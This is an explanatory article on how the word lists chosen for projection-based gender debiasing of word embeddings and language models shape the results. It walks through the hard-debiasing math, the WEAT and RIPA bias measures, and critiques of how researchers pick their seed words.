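# How word lists shape the results of projection-based gender debiasing

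## How projection debiasing works and where word lists enter

Projection-based gender debiasing is a technique for reducing gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs. A programmer computes a "gender direction" from pairs of words such as *she* and *he*, then subtracts from other words' embeddings the part that lies along that direction. Afterwards, *nurse* should be no closer to *she* than to *he*. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) proposed the version that most later work builds on or disputes, usually called hard debiasing.

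Projection debiasing takes a few lines of linear algebra, but someone has to choose which word pairs represent gender, which words should be gender-neutral, and which words (*queen*, *mother*) should keep their gender. Different choices produce different vectors. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a careful list is good enough, others argue that a list brings its makers' assumptions into the result, and a third group holds that projection leaves the stereotypes in place whichever list is used. Most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

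### Words as vectors

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A program computes these numbers from a very large body of text by compressing the record of which words appear near which. It is given no definitions, but words that appear near the same words tend to get similar vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public embedding of Google News articles, made with the program word2vec, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. For most of their experiments they kept 26,377 common lower-case ones.

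The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Hard debiasing first rescales every vector to length 1, so the inner product of two vectors equals their cosine.

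Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In many embeddings, *man* − *woman* is close to *king* − *queen*. It is also close to *computer programmer* − *homemaker*, which is the analogy in the title of the 2016 paper.

The reason for this was unclear for years. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how often words occur together. It uses the ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)), where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other and P(i)P(j) is the probability expected if the words were unrelated. In the paper's model, each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not, and so on), and each attribute influences the neighbouring words independently of the rest. M(i, j) is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum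 with one term per attribute. An embedding built from that logarithm has the same additive structure, so changing a single attribute moves the vector by the same step for every word, and the step from *king* to *queen* is the same as the step from *man* to *woman*.

Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and set to zero every entry that linked the two words of a matched pair, such as *king* and *queen*. Accuracy on analogy questions hardly fell, because the deleted entries are a tiny part of the table and the vector for *queen* is feminine because of how the word co-occurs with the whole remaining vocabulary. For debiasing, this means that a handful of gender pairs can be used to find the gender direction but is not the source of the gender information. They also point out that large language models contain directions of this kind, so work on the older embeddings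 has some bearing on the newer systems.

The theory is a simplification, as its proponents acknowledge, and it doesn't hold well for words with several meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues encountered this problem in 2016. If gender were a single clean attribute, *grandmother* − *grandfather* and *gal* − *guy* would be the same vector, but they differ. Pairs vary because some words have other uses (*man* can be an exclamation or a verb, and people can grandfather a regulation), because different pairs carry different stereotypes, and because any finite body of text adds noise. The method combines several pairs because no single pair gives the gender direction.

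### Finding the gender direction

Here a person chooses words for the first time. The method needs seed pairs, two words each, which are supposed to differ only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten:

- *she–he*, *her–his*, *herself–himself*
- *woman–man*, *girl–boy*, *gal–guy*, *female–male*
- *mother–father*, *daughter–son*
- *Mary–John*

They tested each pair by checking whether words that crowd workers had suggested as female or male by definition lay closer to the matching member of the pair. *Daughter–son* and *herself–himself* each sorted 93% of the words correctly and *Mary–John* sorted 75%, so even in this short list, some pairs represent gender better than others.

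To combine them, take each pair (x, y), find its midpoint m = (x + y)/2, and record how far each word lies from it, x − m and y − m. Ten pairs give twenty such deviations. The gender direction g is their first principal component, the direction of length 1 along which the deviations spread out most. For pairs this amounts to choosing the g that makes

(g·(x₁ − y₁))² + (g·(x₂ − y₂))² + … + (g·(x₁₀ − y₁₀))²

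as large as possible. The squares have a consequence for anyone drawing up a list: a pair whose two words lie far apart pulls harder on g than a pair whose words lie close together, whether or not the extra distance has anything to do with gender.

How the word pairs are centred also matters. One passage of the 2016 paper describes taking principal components of the ten difference vectors. A comment in the source code of Responsibly, a software library that reimplements the method, calls this a mistake, because the released program centres each pair on its own midpoint. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data, and the average of ten *she* − *he* style differences is roughly the gender direction itself. Following the passage literally with standard software would therefore remove most of the gender direction.

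With the ten original pairs, the first component explained most of the variation among the differences, far more than any other component. Ten random vectors showed no such drop after the first component. Bolukbasi and colleagues inferred that one direction captures most of what the pairs share, though their method also works with a subspace of several directions. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than half of the variance. This check would catch a very incoherent seed list, but not ten pairs whose differences align because they all carry the same stereotype.

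### Neutralizing, and the words to leave alone

Neutralizing is the subtraction. For a word w, the part along the gender direction is (w·g)g. The program removes it and rescales what remains to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The new vector has an inner product of 0 with g. The formula does not specify which words to apply it to, and the 2016 method differs from an earlier one on this point.

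Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, removed two directions, *he* − *she* and *man* − *woman*, from every word vector in an embedding trained on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. Before the change, the neighbours of *she* included *lady*, *bubbly* and *ditzy*. Afterwards its nearest neighbour was *he*, and *guy* had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. Schmidt wanted to see what the language of the reviews would look like without gender, so making *she* and *he* near-synonyms suited his purpose, but a search engine or translation program still needs to distinguish *queen* from *king*.

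Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore added a list of gender-specific words that the program does not neutralize, so that *queen* keeps its female association while *nurse* loses it. This is the second set of words that people have to choose, and choosing it took more judgement than choosing the seed pairs. They started with WordNet, a large lexical database, and extracted every word whose definition contained one of fourteen terms such as *female*, *husband* or *grandmother*. This produced hundreds of candidates, including *mating*, whose definition mentions a male and a female although the word is specific to neither. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and kept 218.

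Their rule was to treat a word as neutral when in doubt, because they had web search in mind as the application. They treated clothing as neutral because people of every gender wear any given garment, even where the dictionary defines a vest as a men's undergarment. They acknowledged that some of these choices are subjective, and gave *beard*, *estrogen* and *rabbi* as examples of words with a strong gender association but real exceptions. The gender-specific list includes *beard* and *estrogen* but not *rabbi*. It also includes *housewife*, *handyman*, *maid*, *ballerina*, *feminism*, *deer* and *lion*. Words on the list keep their gender component after debiasing, while *nurse*, *homemaker* and *programmer* lose theirs. When a word has two senses, the choice may suit only one of them. Nursing as a profession has no gender but nursing a baby does, and a static embedding has a single vector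 for both.

Because their list of 218 gender-specific words couldn't cover a vocabulary of 3 million, Bolukbasi et al. (2016) trained a classifier to extend it. They also advised users to adapt the choice of words to the application.

### Equalizing

Neutralizing a word does not guarantee that it is equally close to both words in a gendered pair. A neutralized word w is equally close to x and y when w·x = w·y, or w·(x − y) = 0. Since w is at right angles to g, this holds if x − y points along g. But real pairs also differ in other ways. *Grandmother* is much closer to *babysit* than *grandfather* is, and by more than the general female–male difference accounts for, so removing g from *babysit* closes only part of the gap.

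Equalizing closes it by changing the pair. The program replaces the two words with vectors that are identical except along g, where they are mirror images. Let μ be the average of x and y, and let ν be that average with its gender component removed, ν = μ − (μ·g)g. Then, with x as the word on the positive side of the pair,

x′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

y′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root restores both vectors to length 1. Every neutralized word now has the same inner product with x′ as with y′ and is equally distant from both.

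This requires another list, the equality pairs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues provide it on their code page as a separate file, partly produced by crowd workers, alongside files for the seed pairs and the exempt words. *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, a documentation page for WEFE, another software package for embedding bias, prints all 52 pairs. Most are what one would expect (*king–queen*, *uncle–aunt*, *congressman–congresswoman*), but the list also has *monastery–convent*, *prostate cancer–ovarian cancer*, *gelding–mare* and *fella–granny*. A gelding is a castrated horse, so that pair differs in more than sex, and a fella and a granny differ in age. Equalizing removes those other differences too, so a neutral word such as *retirement* would be exactly as close to *fella* as to *granny*. The list also omits the seed pairs *gal–guy* and *Mary–John*, as well as the singular *wife–husband*,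 though it includes *wives–husbands*.

Equalizing even a sensible pair can erase a useful distinction. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues note that a program should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and equalizing would remove that difference. Partly for this reason, they also proposed soft debiasing, which replaces the two steps with a single linear transformation of all the vectors. The transformation is chosen to keep the vectors' inner products close to the originals while shrinking the gender component of the neutral words. A tuning parameter sets the balance between these two aims, and at very high values the result is the same as neutralizing.

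Another repair is to remove the entire space spanned by the differences between the listed pairs, not only their first principal component. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that this makes each remaining word unbiased with respect to all of those pairs. Here "unbiased" means that, in the corpus statistics implied by the new vectors, the two words of a pair are interchangeable as neighbours of the word in question. The proof assumes an embedding that reproduces its co-occurrence statistics without error, and it requires leaving the vectors at their original lengths, which the 2016 recipe does not do.

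This result is strong, but it holds only for the pairs on the list. Removing *man* − *woman* from a word doesn't guarantee that the word is neutral between *policeman* and *policewoman*, because the difference between those two may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also confirm that some words need to be exempt. Their definition of bias doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a word's proper meaning, so applying the subtraction to every word could lose the analogy *king* is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman*.

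### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the gender direction is g = (1, 0), with female on the positive side. A word's first coordinate is then its gender component, and its second is everything else. Let *nurse* and *woman* both be (0.6, 0.8) and *man* be (−0.8, 0.6), so that all three have length 1. Giving *nurse* and *woman* the same vector is unrealistic, but it makes the starting bias as large as possible.

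The inner product of *nurse* with g is 0.6, so neutralizing *nurse* subtracts 0.6 × (1, 0) from it. That leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1).

Equalizing *woman* and *man* starts with their average, (−0.1, 0.7). Removing its gender component leaves ν = (0, 0.7). Each equalized vector must have length 1, so its component along g has magnitude √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.714. *Woman* therefore becomes (0.714, 0.7) and *man* becomes (−0.714, 0.7).

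| Stage | *nurse* | *woman* | *man* | *nurse*·*woman* | *nurse*·*man* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| After neutralizing | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After equalizing | (0, 1) | (0.714, 0.7) | (−0.714, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The middle row shows why the second step is needed. *Nurse* no longer has a gender component, but it is still closer to *woman* than to *man* because the two words also differ in their second coordinate.

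The same toy space shows what the lists do. Put *queen* at (0.6, 0.8) and *king* at (−0.6, 0.8). If both are on the exempt list they stay where they are. If somebody forgets them, neutralizing sends each of them to (0, 1), and the embedding no longer has any way to tell a king from a queen, or either of them from a nurse. (With 300 dimensions the last confusion wouldn't arise, since 299 directions remain to keep royalty and medicine apart.)

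The result also depends on the seed pairs. Suppose a different ten pairs had produced the direction (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of *nurse* with this direction is 0.96, and subtracting the projection and rescaling gives (−0.6, 0.8). *Nurse* is now neutral along the new direction, but along the old one it has gone from leaning female to leaning male by the same amount. The angle between the two directions is much larger than one would expect from swapping a few reasonable pairs, but a word is only ever neutral with respect to a particular list.

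### Measuring the bias that remains

Testing the result takes words as well, and this is the last point at which a person chooses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined two measures of their own. Direct bias is the average size of the gender component over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × the sum over w in N of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 1 a small component counts a little, and with c = 0 any overlap at all counts in full. For a set of 327 occupation words and c = 1 they found 0.08 in the Google News embedding. The documentation of Responsibly shows a similar 0.073 before debiasing and about 0.000000002 after it. The second number is no evidence that the method works, since the program measures along the very direction it has just removed. (Crowd workers who rated analogies from the embedding, a more independent check, also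 found fewer stereotypes after debiasing.)

Indirect bias concerns two neutral words whose similarity comes from a gender association they share. *Receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, and one may suspect that this has little to do with sport. The measure compares the similarity of two words before and after removing g. Write w⊥ and v⊥ for the words w and v without their gender components. Then

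β(w, v) = (w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w·v)

In three dimensions, with g = (1, 0, 0), the words (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.36. Removing the first coordinate leaves them at right angles, so β is 100% and gender accounts for all of their similarity. In the real embedding, β was 67% for *receptionist* and *softball* and −1% for *pitcher* and *softball*. β depends on the seed pairs because they determine g, and it doesn't measure gender associations that lie outside g.

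Most later studies use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. *Science* published the final version of the paper in April 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

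WEAT needs four sets of words, two sets of targets X and Y (mathematics words and arts words, say) and two sets of attributes A and B (male words and female words). For a single word w, the association is

s(w) = the mean of cos(w, a) over A − the mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

(the mean of s over X − the mean of s over Y) / the standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size runs from −2 to 2, where 0 means no difference. To get a p-value, researchers repeatedly divide the target words at random into two new sets and count how often the difference is larger than the observed one.

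*Are We Consistently Biased* (2019) describes the standard version as ten such tests with fixed word sets. Tests 6 to 8 concern gender. Test 6 compares career and family words with men's and women's names, test 7 covers mathematics and arts, and test 8 covers science and arts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took the words from earlier psychology studies and deliberately invented none. On a large web-based embedding, they found effect sizes of 1.81, 1.06 and 1.24 for the three tests, respectively. These results call for some caution because *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artifact of how vectors are spread through the space.

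Borrowed lists protect against cherry-picking, but they can still overlap with the lists used for debiasing. In the mathematics and arts test, the male words are *male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his* and *son*, and the female words are *female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers* and *daughter*. Seven of the eight words on each side form pairs in the 2016 equality file. Hard debiasing gives a neutralized target word like *algebra* the same cosine with both members of each of these pairs, so its association shrinks to one eighth of the difference between its cosines with *him* and *hers*. The science and arts test uses different kinship terms, but the association reduces to the same quantity.

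A drop in the raw association on these tests is therefore almost guaranteed. The effect size can still be large, because it is the remaining association divided by the standard deviation, and both can be small. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that when each set holds a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however slight the association. They found that *door* was significantly more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but significantly more female when they were *man* and *woman*.

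## The case that well-chosen word lists are good enough

Defenders of word lists claim that ordinary pairs such as *she–he* and *daughter–son* agree closely enough to locate a gender direction, though they don't claim that ten pairs capture everything about gender. They also claim that subtracting this direction removes most of the stereotypes a user would notice while leaving the vectors as useful as before. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied most of the evidence in 2016. A 2019 theorem gives conditions under which projection is exactly the right operation.

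The 2016 team had a practical harm in mind. Suppose someone searches a university website for a computer science PhD student, and the directory holds many pages that differ only in the student's name. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine that relies on it could rank John's page above Mary's. One might object that the embedding merely reflects society. Bolukbasi and colleagues replied that software should at least not amplify the bias, and they recommended erring on the side of neutrality. (Their published equality list leaves out *Mary–John*, so hard debiasing should shrink this particular gap but doesn't guarantee that it closes.)

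### How well the ten pairs represent gender

To check their seed pairs, the researchers asked US crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and separately for words that are female or male by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. For each type, they kept the 50 most frequent suggestions per gender, giving two test sets of 100 words. The table shows, for each seed pair, what share of each set lay closer to the pair's word of the same gender.

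| Seed pair | Gendered by definition | Gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| *she–he* | 92% | 89% |
| *her–his* | 84% | 87% |
| *woman–man* | 90% | 83% |
| *Mary–John* | 75% | 87% |
| *herself–himself* | 93% | 89% |
| *daughter–son* | 93% | 91% |
| *mother–father* | 91% | 85% |
| *gal–guy* | 85% | 85% |
| *girl–boy* | 90% | 86% |
| *female–male* | 84% | 75% |

With only 100 words per set, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, but *Mary–John* is clearly worse than the others at definitions. The workers also saw examples before they answered (*queen* and *dude* for one list, *nurse* and *pink* for the other), so the test words aren't fully independent of the researchers' own idea of gender. Still, every pair scores far above the 50% expected from guessing.

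The pairs average 88% on definitions and 86% on stereotypes. This supports the defenders' case, because it suggests that stereotypes lie along much the same direction as definitions and that one subtraction can reduce them. It also means that seed pairs can't be used to separate stereotypes from definitions, so that distinction has to come from the exempt list.

Two further results suggest that the direction isn't specific to one embedding. The researchers projected occupation words onto *she* − *he* in the Google News embedding and in one that a different program (GloVe) had learned from web pages. The two rankings of occupations correlated at 0.81. The Google News ranking also correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

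The first component of the ten differences is dominant, which also supports the view that well-chosen word lists are good enough. But the researchers treated the single gender direction as a hypothesis, because the differences aren't parallel in practice. They also conceded that the choice of gender-specific words "is subjective and ideally should be customized" to the application.

### Fewer stereotyped analogies

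The main test of the debiased embedding used analogies. A program scored pairs of words x and y by cos(*she* − *he*, x − y), which is highest when the two differences point the same way. It ignored pairs more than 60 degrees apart, since two loosely related words rarely make a sensible analogy. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 150 results made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

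Before debiasing, a majority of the workers called 19% of the analogies stereotyped, including *sewing–carpentry* and *nurse–surgeon*, compared with 6% after hard debiasing. In the published ratings, at least six workers called 29 analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 9 after. If five votes are enough, the counts are 38 and 13, so the improvement doesn't depend on the threshold. The number of gender-appropriate analogies stayed about the same. For the puzzle "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?", the original embedding gives *nurse* and the debiased one gives *physician*. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

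Some of this improvement follows automatically from the method. After equalizing, *she* − *he* lies exactly along the gender direction g. The difference between two neutralized words has no component along g, so any analogy between them scores zero. The program therefore can't generate *nurse–surgeon*, even if those words retain other traces of gender. Every analogy on the published list after debiasing contains at least one exempt word, even *elephant–lion* and *deer–elk*, where *lion* and *deer* are exempt.

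The nine remaining stereotyped analogies include *hostess–bartender*, *maid–housekeeper* and *ballerina–dancer*, and each contains a word that the researchers had exempted. This gives some support to the case for word lists, because anyone who objects to these analogies knows which entries to reconsider.

Debiasing also did little damage to performance on standard tests. On two tests of whether related words have similar vectors, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. On an analogy test, the score stayed at 57.0. The results for the full embedding of 3 million words and phrases were similar (76.1 to 76.5, 70.0 to 69.7, and 71.2 both times). This is reassuring for general use, though one would expect small changes because the method removes only one of 300 dimensions and the tests mostly concern words unrelated to gender.

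Evidence on indirect bias was more limited. Before debiasing, *receptionist* and *waitress* were among the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of an axis from *softball* to *football*. Afterwards, the top three were *pitcher*, *infielder* and *major leaguer*. Bolukbasi and colleagues presented this as a promising example but acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure it against.

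### Whether a single straight direction is enough

Subtracting a direction only makes sense if word vectors encode gender linearly. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption and that there is no obvious reason for a complicated social phenomenon to be linear. They built a non-linear version of hard debiasing. It first maps the vectors into a higher-dimensional space, where removing a straight direction corresponds to removing a curved one in the original space.

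Non-linear versions of projection did no better than the ordinary linear one. In one test, Vargas and Cotterell correlated each profession's original bias with the number of male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours. For the Google News embedding, the correlation was 0.740 before debiasing, 0.675 after ordinary projection, and between 0.675 and 0.708 after the non-linear versions. (A correlation of 0.675 is still high, and critics of projection emphasize the bias that remains.) The non-linear versions also showed no advantage on WEAT or word similarity. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that the linear assumption is suitable, but allowed that some other non-linear method might work better.

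This supports the geometry of the 2016 method more than its word lists. They neutralized every word in their main experiments, so those results did not depend on the choice of words to exempt.

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to large language models, where a word's vector changes with its context. They used nine of the ten original pairs, omitting *Mary–John* because they were studying first names. In each of four open models, they averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. The first component explained 32–42% of the variance, far more than any other component. With random word pairs, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. The result is weaker than in 2016, and the Responsibly library would reject it because it requires the first component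 to explain at least half the variance.

They then tested how much gender information the direction holds. They trained a classifier to predict whether a first name is mostly female or mostly male, using either the name's whole vector or just its inner product with the gender direction. With logistic regression, the accuracies were:

| Model | Whole vector | Gender direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% |
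| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% |

A single number can outperform the vector it came from because the classifier had only about 330 names to learn from, and a long vector makes it easier to fit noise. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well the gender direction works somewhat. Still, pairs that people chose for a 2016 word embedding recovered much of the usable gender information in models from 2024, though they did least well in Mistral.

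The construction is still used for debiasing too. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes taking the difference between a model's internal vectors for phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then extracting the first principal component of many such differences. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) builds its bias-correcting vectors from contrasting prompts in much the same way.

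In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found a gender direction by giving each model sentences built around gender-coded adjectives and weighting its internal vectors by how strongly it predicted a female or male answer. Projecting that direction out of a single layer lowered their bias score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The older technique of subtracting the average "male" vector from the average "female" one lowered Llama's score only to 0.60. Removing one direction can therefore greatly reduce measured bias, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which direction is removed. Cyberey and colleagues still needed a human-made vocabulary of gendered answers and adjectives, and they assumed that gender is one-dimensional.

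### The theorem behind projection

The experiments don't show whether projection works for a reason or just happens to pass the tests. The defenders' best answer is a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst that removing the whole span of the differences between paired words leaves every other word unbiased with respect to those pairs. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to training the embedding on an unbiased corpus.

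The proof relies on a fact about word2vec's skip-gram method. The program learns two vectors for each word, a word vector x and a context vector x_c, and users normally discard the second after training. If the program fits its data perfectly, then for any words w and x

w·x_c = PMI(w, x) − log k

where PMI(w, x) is the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio P(w, x) / (P(w)P(x)), and k is a setting of the training program. The argument then runs as follows:

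1. Call w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if PMI(w, x) = PMI(w, y). This is the same as P(w | x) = P(w | y), so w is equally likely to appear near either word.
2. By the equation above, PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c).
3. Assume that every context vector is the word vector multiplied by one positive constant, x_c = λx. The difference becomes λ w·(x − y), which is zero exactly when w is at right angles to x − y.
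4. Let B be the space spanned by x − y for all the listed pairs, and replace each remaining word w with w minus its projection onto B. The new vector is at right angles to every x − y, so w is now unbiased with respect to every pair.

The debiased vectors imply a new table of co-occurrence statistics, in which the two words of each pair have the same relationship to every remaining word. Training on a corpus with that table, again with a perfect fit, would give the debiased embedding (up to a rotation). The proof establishes this equivalence only for the table and doesn't construct a text that would produce it.

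Real embeddings don't meet these conditions exactly. A table for 3 million words has 9 trillion entries, and a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce them all. The assumption in step 3 comes from a companion paper, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*. A revised version lists it explicitly, along with the requirement that the word and context vectors each span the whole space, and describes the conditions as idealized. Its defence is that they can explain why a method works without holding exactly. (A programmer who had kept the context vectors could avoid step 3 by removing x_c − y_c instead.)

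Step 1 uses the word list, and a different list gives a different unbiased corpus. The theorem holds whether or not the list is well chosen.

For hard debiasing, the guarantee is only approximate until the equalizing step adjusts the listed pairs themselves. This is because the differences between the words in each of ten pairs can span ten dimensions, and the 2016 method removes only one.

### A measure that should depend less on the chosen words

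The same three researchers used the theorem to derive a replacement for WEAT, the relational inner product association or RIPA. For a word w it is

RIPA(w; b) = w·b

where b is a direction of length 1. With a single pair, b = (x − y) / ‖x − y‖. With several pairs, b is the first principal component of their differences. For gender, this is simply the component that hard debiasing removes, except that w keeps its original length.

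What makes RIPA attractive is its link to the training text. For a single pair, under the same conditions as before (and a further one about how often a word occurs near itself),

RIPA(w; b) = log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)] / √(λ(α − csPMI(x, y)))

Here α is a negative constant and csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), which is higher for words that often occur together. The numerator measures how much more likely w is to appear near x than near y. The denominator depends only on the pair.

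RIPA's inventors gave several reasons to trust it more than WEAT. If *king* is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman* holds exactly in the embedding, then both pairs have the same csPMI and give the same numerator for every w, so they give the same score. The inventors expected choosing one of these pairs over the other to have a negligible effect, whereas they had shown that changing WEAT's attribute words could reverse a result. RIPA also approaches zero when x and y are unrelated, so a badly matched pair tends to give a weak score. It can't exceed the length of w, which makes scores from different pairs comparable.

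RIPA has no significance test, and its inventors thought it shouldn't have one. Whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, and the vectors alone don't reveal that.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured csPMI on Wikipedia for the "family" pairs in a standard analogy test, such as *boy–girl*, and found a mean of −11.2 and a variance of 2.9. With the 2019 estimate α = −1, these figures suggest that the change in the denominator for a pair one standard deviation from the mean would shift the RIPA score by roughly 8 or 9%. That is a small change, but the numerator can also differ between pairs, and only tests with different pairs can show by how much.

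### What the defenders need to be true

The first requirement is that reasonable lists give gender directions that are fairly close together. If two directions are θ degrees apart, a word neutralized along one can still have a component of up to sin θ along the other. That maximum is 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 30 degrees, while the average component for occupation words before any debiasing was only 0.08. Most words would keep much less than the maximum.

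Theoretical work gives some reason to think that well-chosen word lists can be good enough. In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, analogies largely survived when they added noise to the co-occurrence statistics and deleted 85% of the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that words with several senses and pairs that rarely occur together disrupt analogies. On Wikipedia, analogies between common countries and their capitals were correct 95% of the time, and the two words of a typical pair occurred together about 3,400 times. The figures were 84% and 1,855 times for family pairs, and 9% and 19 times for countries and currencies. A careful list-maker would therefore choose frequent words with one main sense, which is also why the 2016 team liked *she–he*.

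The second requirement is that someone can identify the gendered words, and the gender direction is little help with this. The 2019 researchers compared RIPA scores in a Wikipedia embedding with the scores that the underlying text would give. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average size of the score was almost the same in both (0.119 in the embedding and 0.125 in the text). But the embedding raised the average from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words, which debiasing should change, and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 properly gendered words, which debiasing should leave alone. Negative scores mean female, and *nurse* scored −1.047 while *queen* scored −0.826. A program that exempted words according to the size of their gender component would therefore protect *nurse* before *queen*.

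## The case that seed words carry their makers' assumptions into the result

Anyone who picks seed words is also deciding what counts as gender. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias and tested how much the results depended on the words. Some sets contained the stereotypes that researchers hoped to detect, and many came with no explanation for the choice of words.

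They studied how bias is measured and expressly left debiasing aside. They had in mind a social scientist who trains an embedding on a small collection of texts to learn about the people who wrote them. But one of the two methods they tested computes the principal component that hard debiasing removes, so part of their evidence applies directly to debiasing.

### Where the words come from

Antoniak and Mimno sorted the 18 papers by the source of their seed words. Some papers drew on several sources, so the counts add up to more than 18.

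| Source | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the text under study | 7 | Frequent words with unintended meanings slip in |
| Re-used from earlier research on bias | 7 | Frequency and meaning may differ in the new text |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may skip their own checks |
| Picked by hand | 5 | Depends on the authors to correct their own biases |
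| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | Earlier validation may not hold in a new domain |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes end up in the list |
| Government population data | 2 | Mostly US data, with official categories |

Researchers most often reused the lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. An advantage of reuse is that many people have tried the words on many datasets, but a questionable choice can also spread from paper to paper without anyone re-examining it.

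This still happens in work on large language models. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tests models for racial bias with ten African-American names. Eight of them, including *Alonzo*, *Jamel* and *Leroy*, also appear in the list that Caliskan-Islam's team used. The paper's list of harmless objects includes a walkman and a camcorder. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) adopts a pool of "marginalized identities" from a 2025 paper. The pool contains *cake*, *candy*, *chocolate* and *fries* alongside words such as *disabled*, *gay* and *muslim*.

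### How the choice changes a measurement

Antoniak and Mimno trained 100-dimensional word2vec embeddings on four small collections: New York Times articles from April to June 2016 (7 million words), Wikipedia articles (99 million), Goodreads reviews of romance novels (25 million) and Goodreads reviews of history and biography (14 million). They drew 20 bootstrap samples from each collection, selecting documents at random so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and trained a separate embedding on each sample. The spread across the 20 embeddings shows how much a result depends on which documents happened to be in the collection.

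One test compares six published sets of female words with the average vector of a list of unpleasant words, as a scholar might do to find out whether reviewers write more negatively about women in one genre than in another. The six sets gave similar results for romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography reviews, so whether the scholar found a difference between the genres would depend on whose set she used. The results varied similarly in the pretrained Google News embedding.

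Some of this disagreement is expected. One of the six sets consists of occupations stereotyped as female, such as *nanny* and *receptionist*, and there is no reason it should behave like *she* and *woman*. The other five sets are all attempts to define the same thing.

### What a seed set can get wrong

A seed set can define a concept too simply, as when researchers use first names to stand for race or treat gender as two opposite poles. Treating gender this way can hide bias. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) tested how strongly seven masked language models, which predict a missing word in a sentence, associate personality and character traits with gender. RoBERTa-large was the most biased between male and female words and showed little or no bias on a non-binary category. ALBERT showed the most bias on the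 non-binary category but none between male and female words, so a test with only *he*-type and *she*-type words would have missed its bias.

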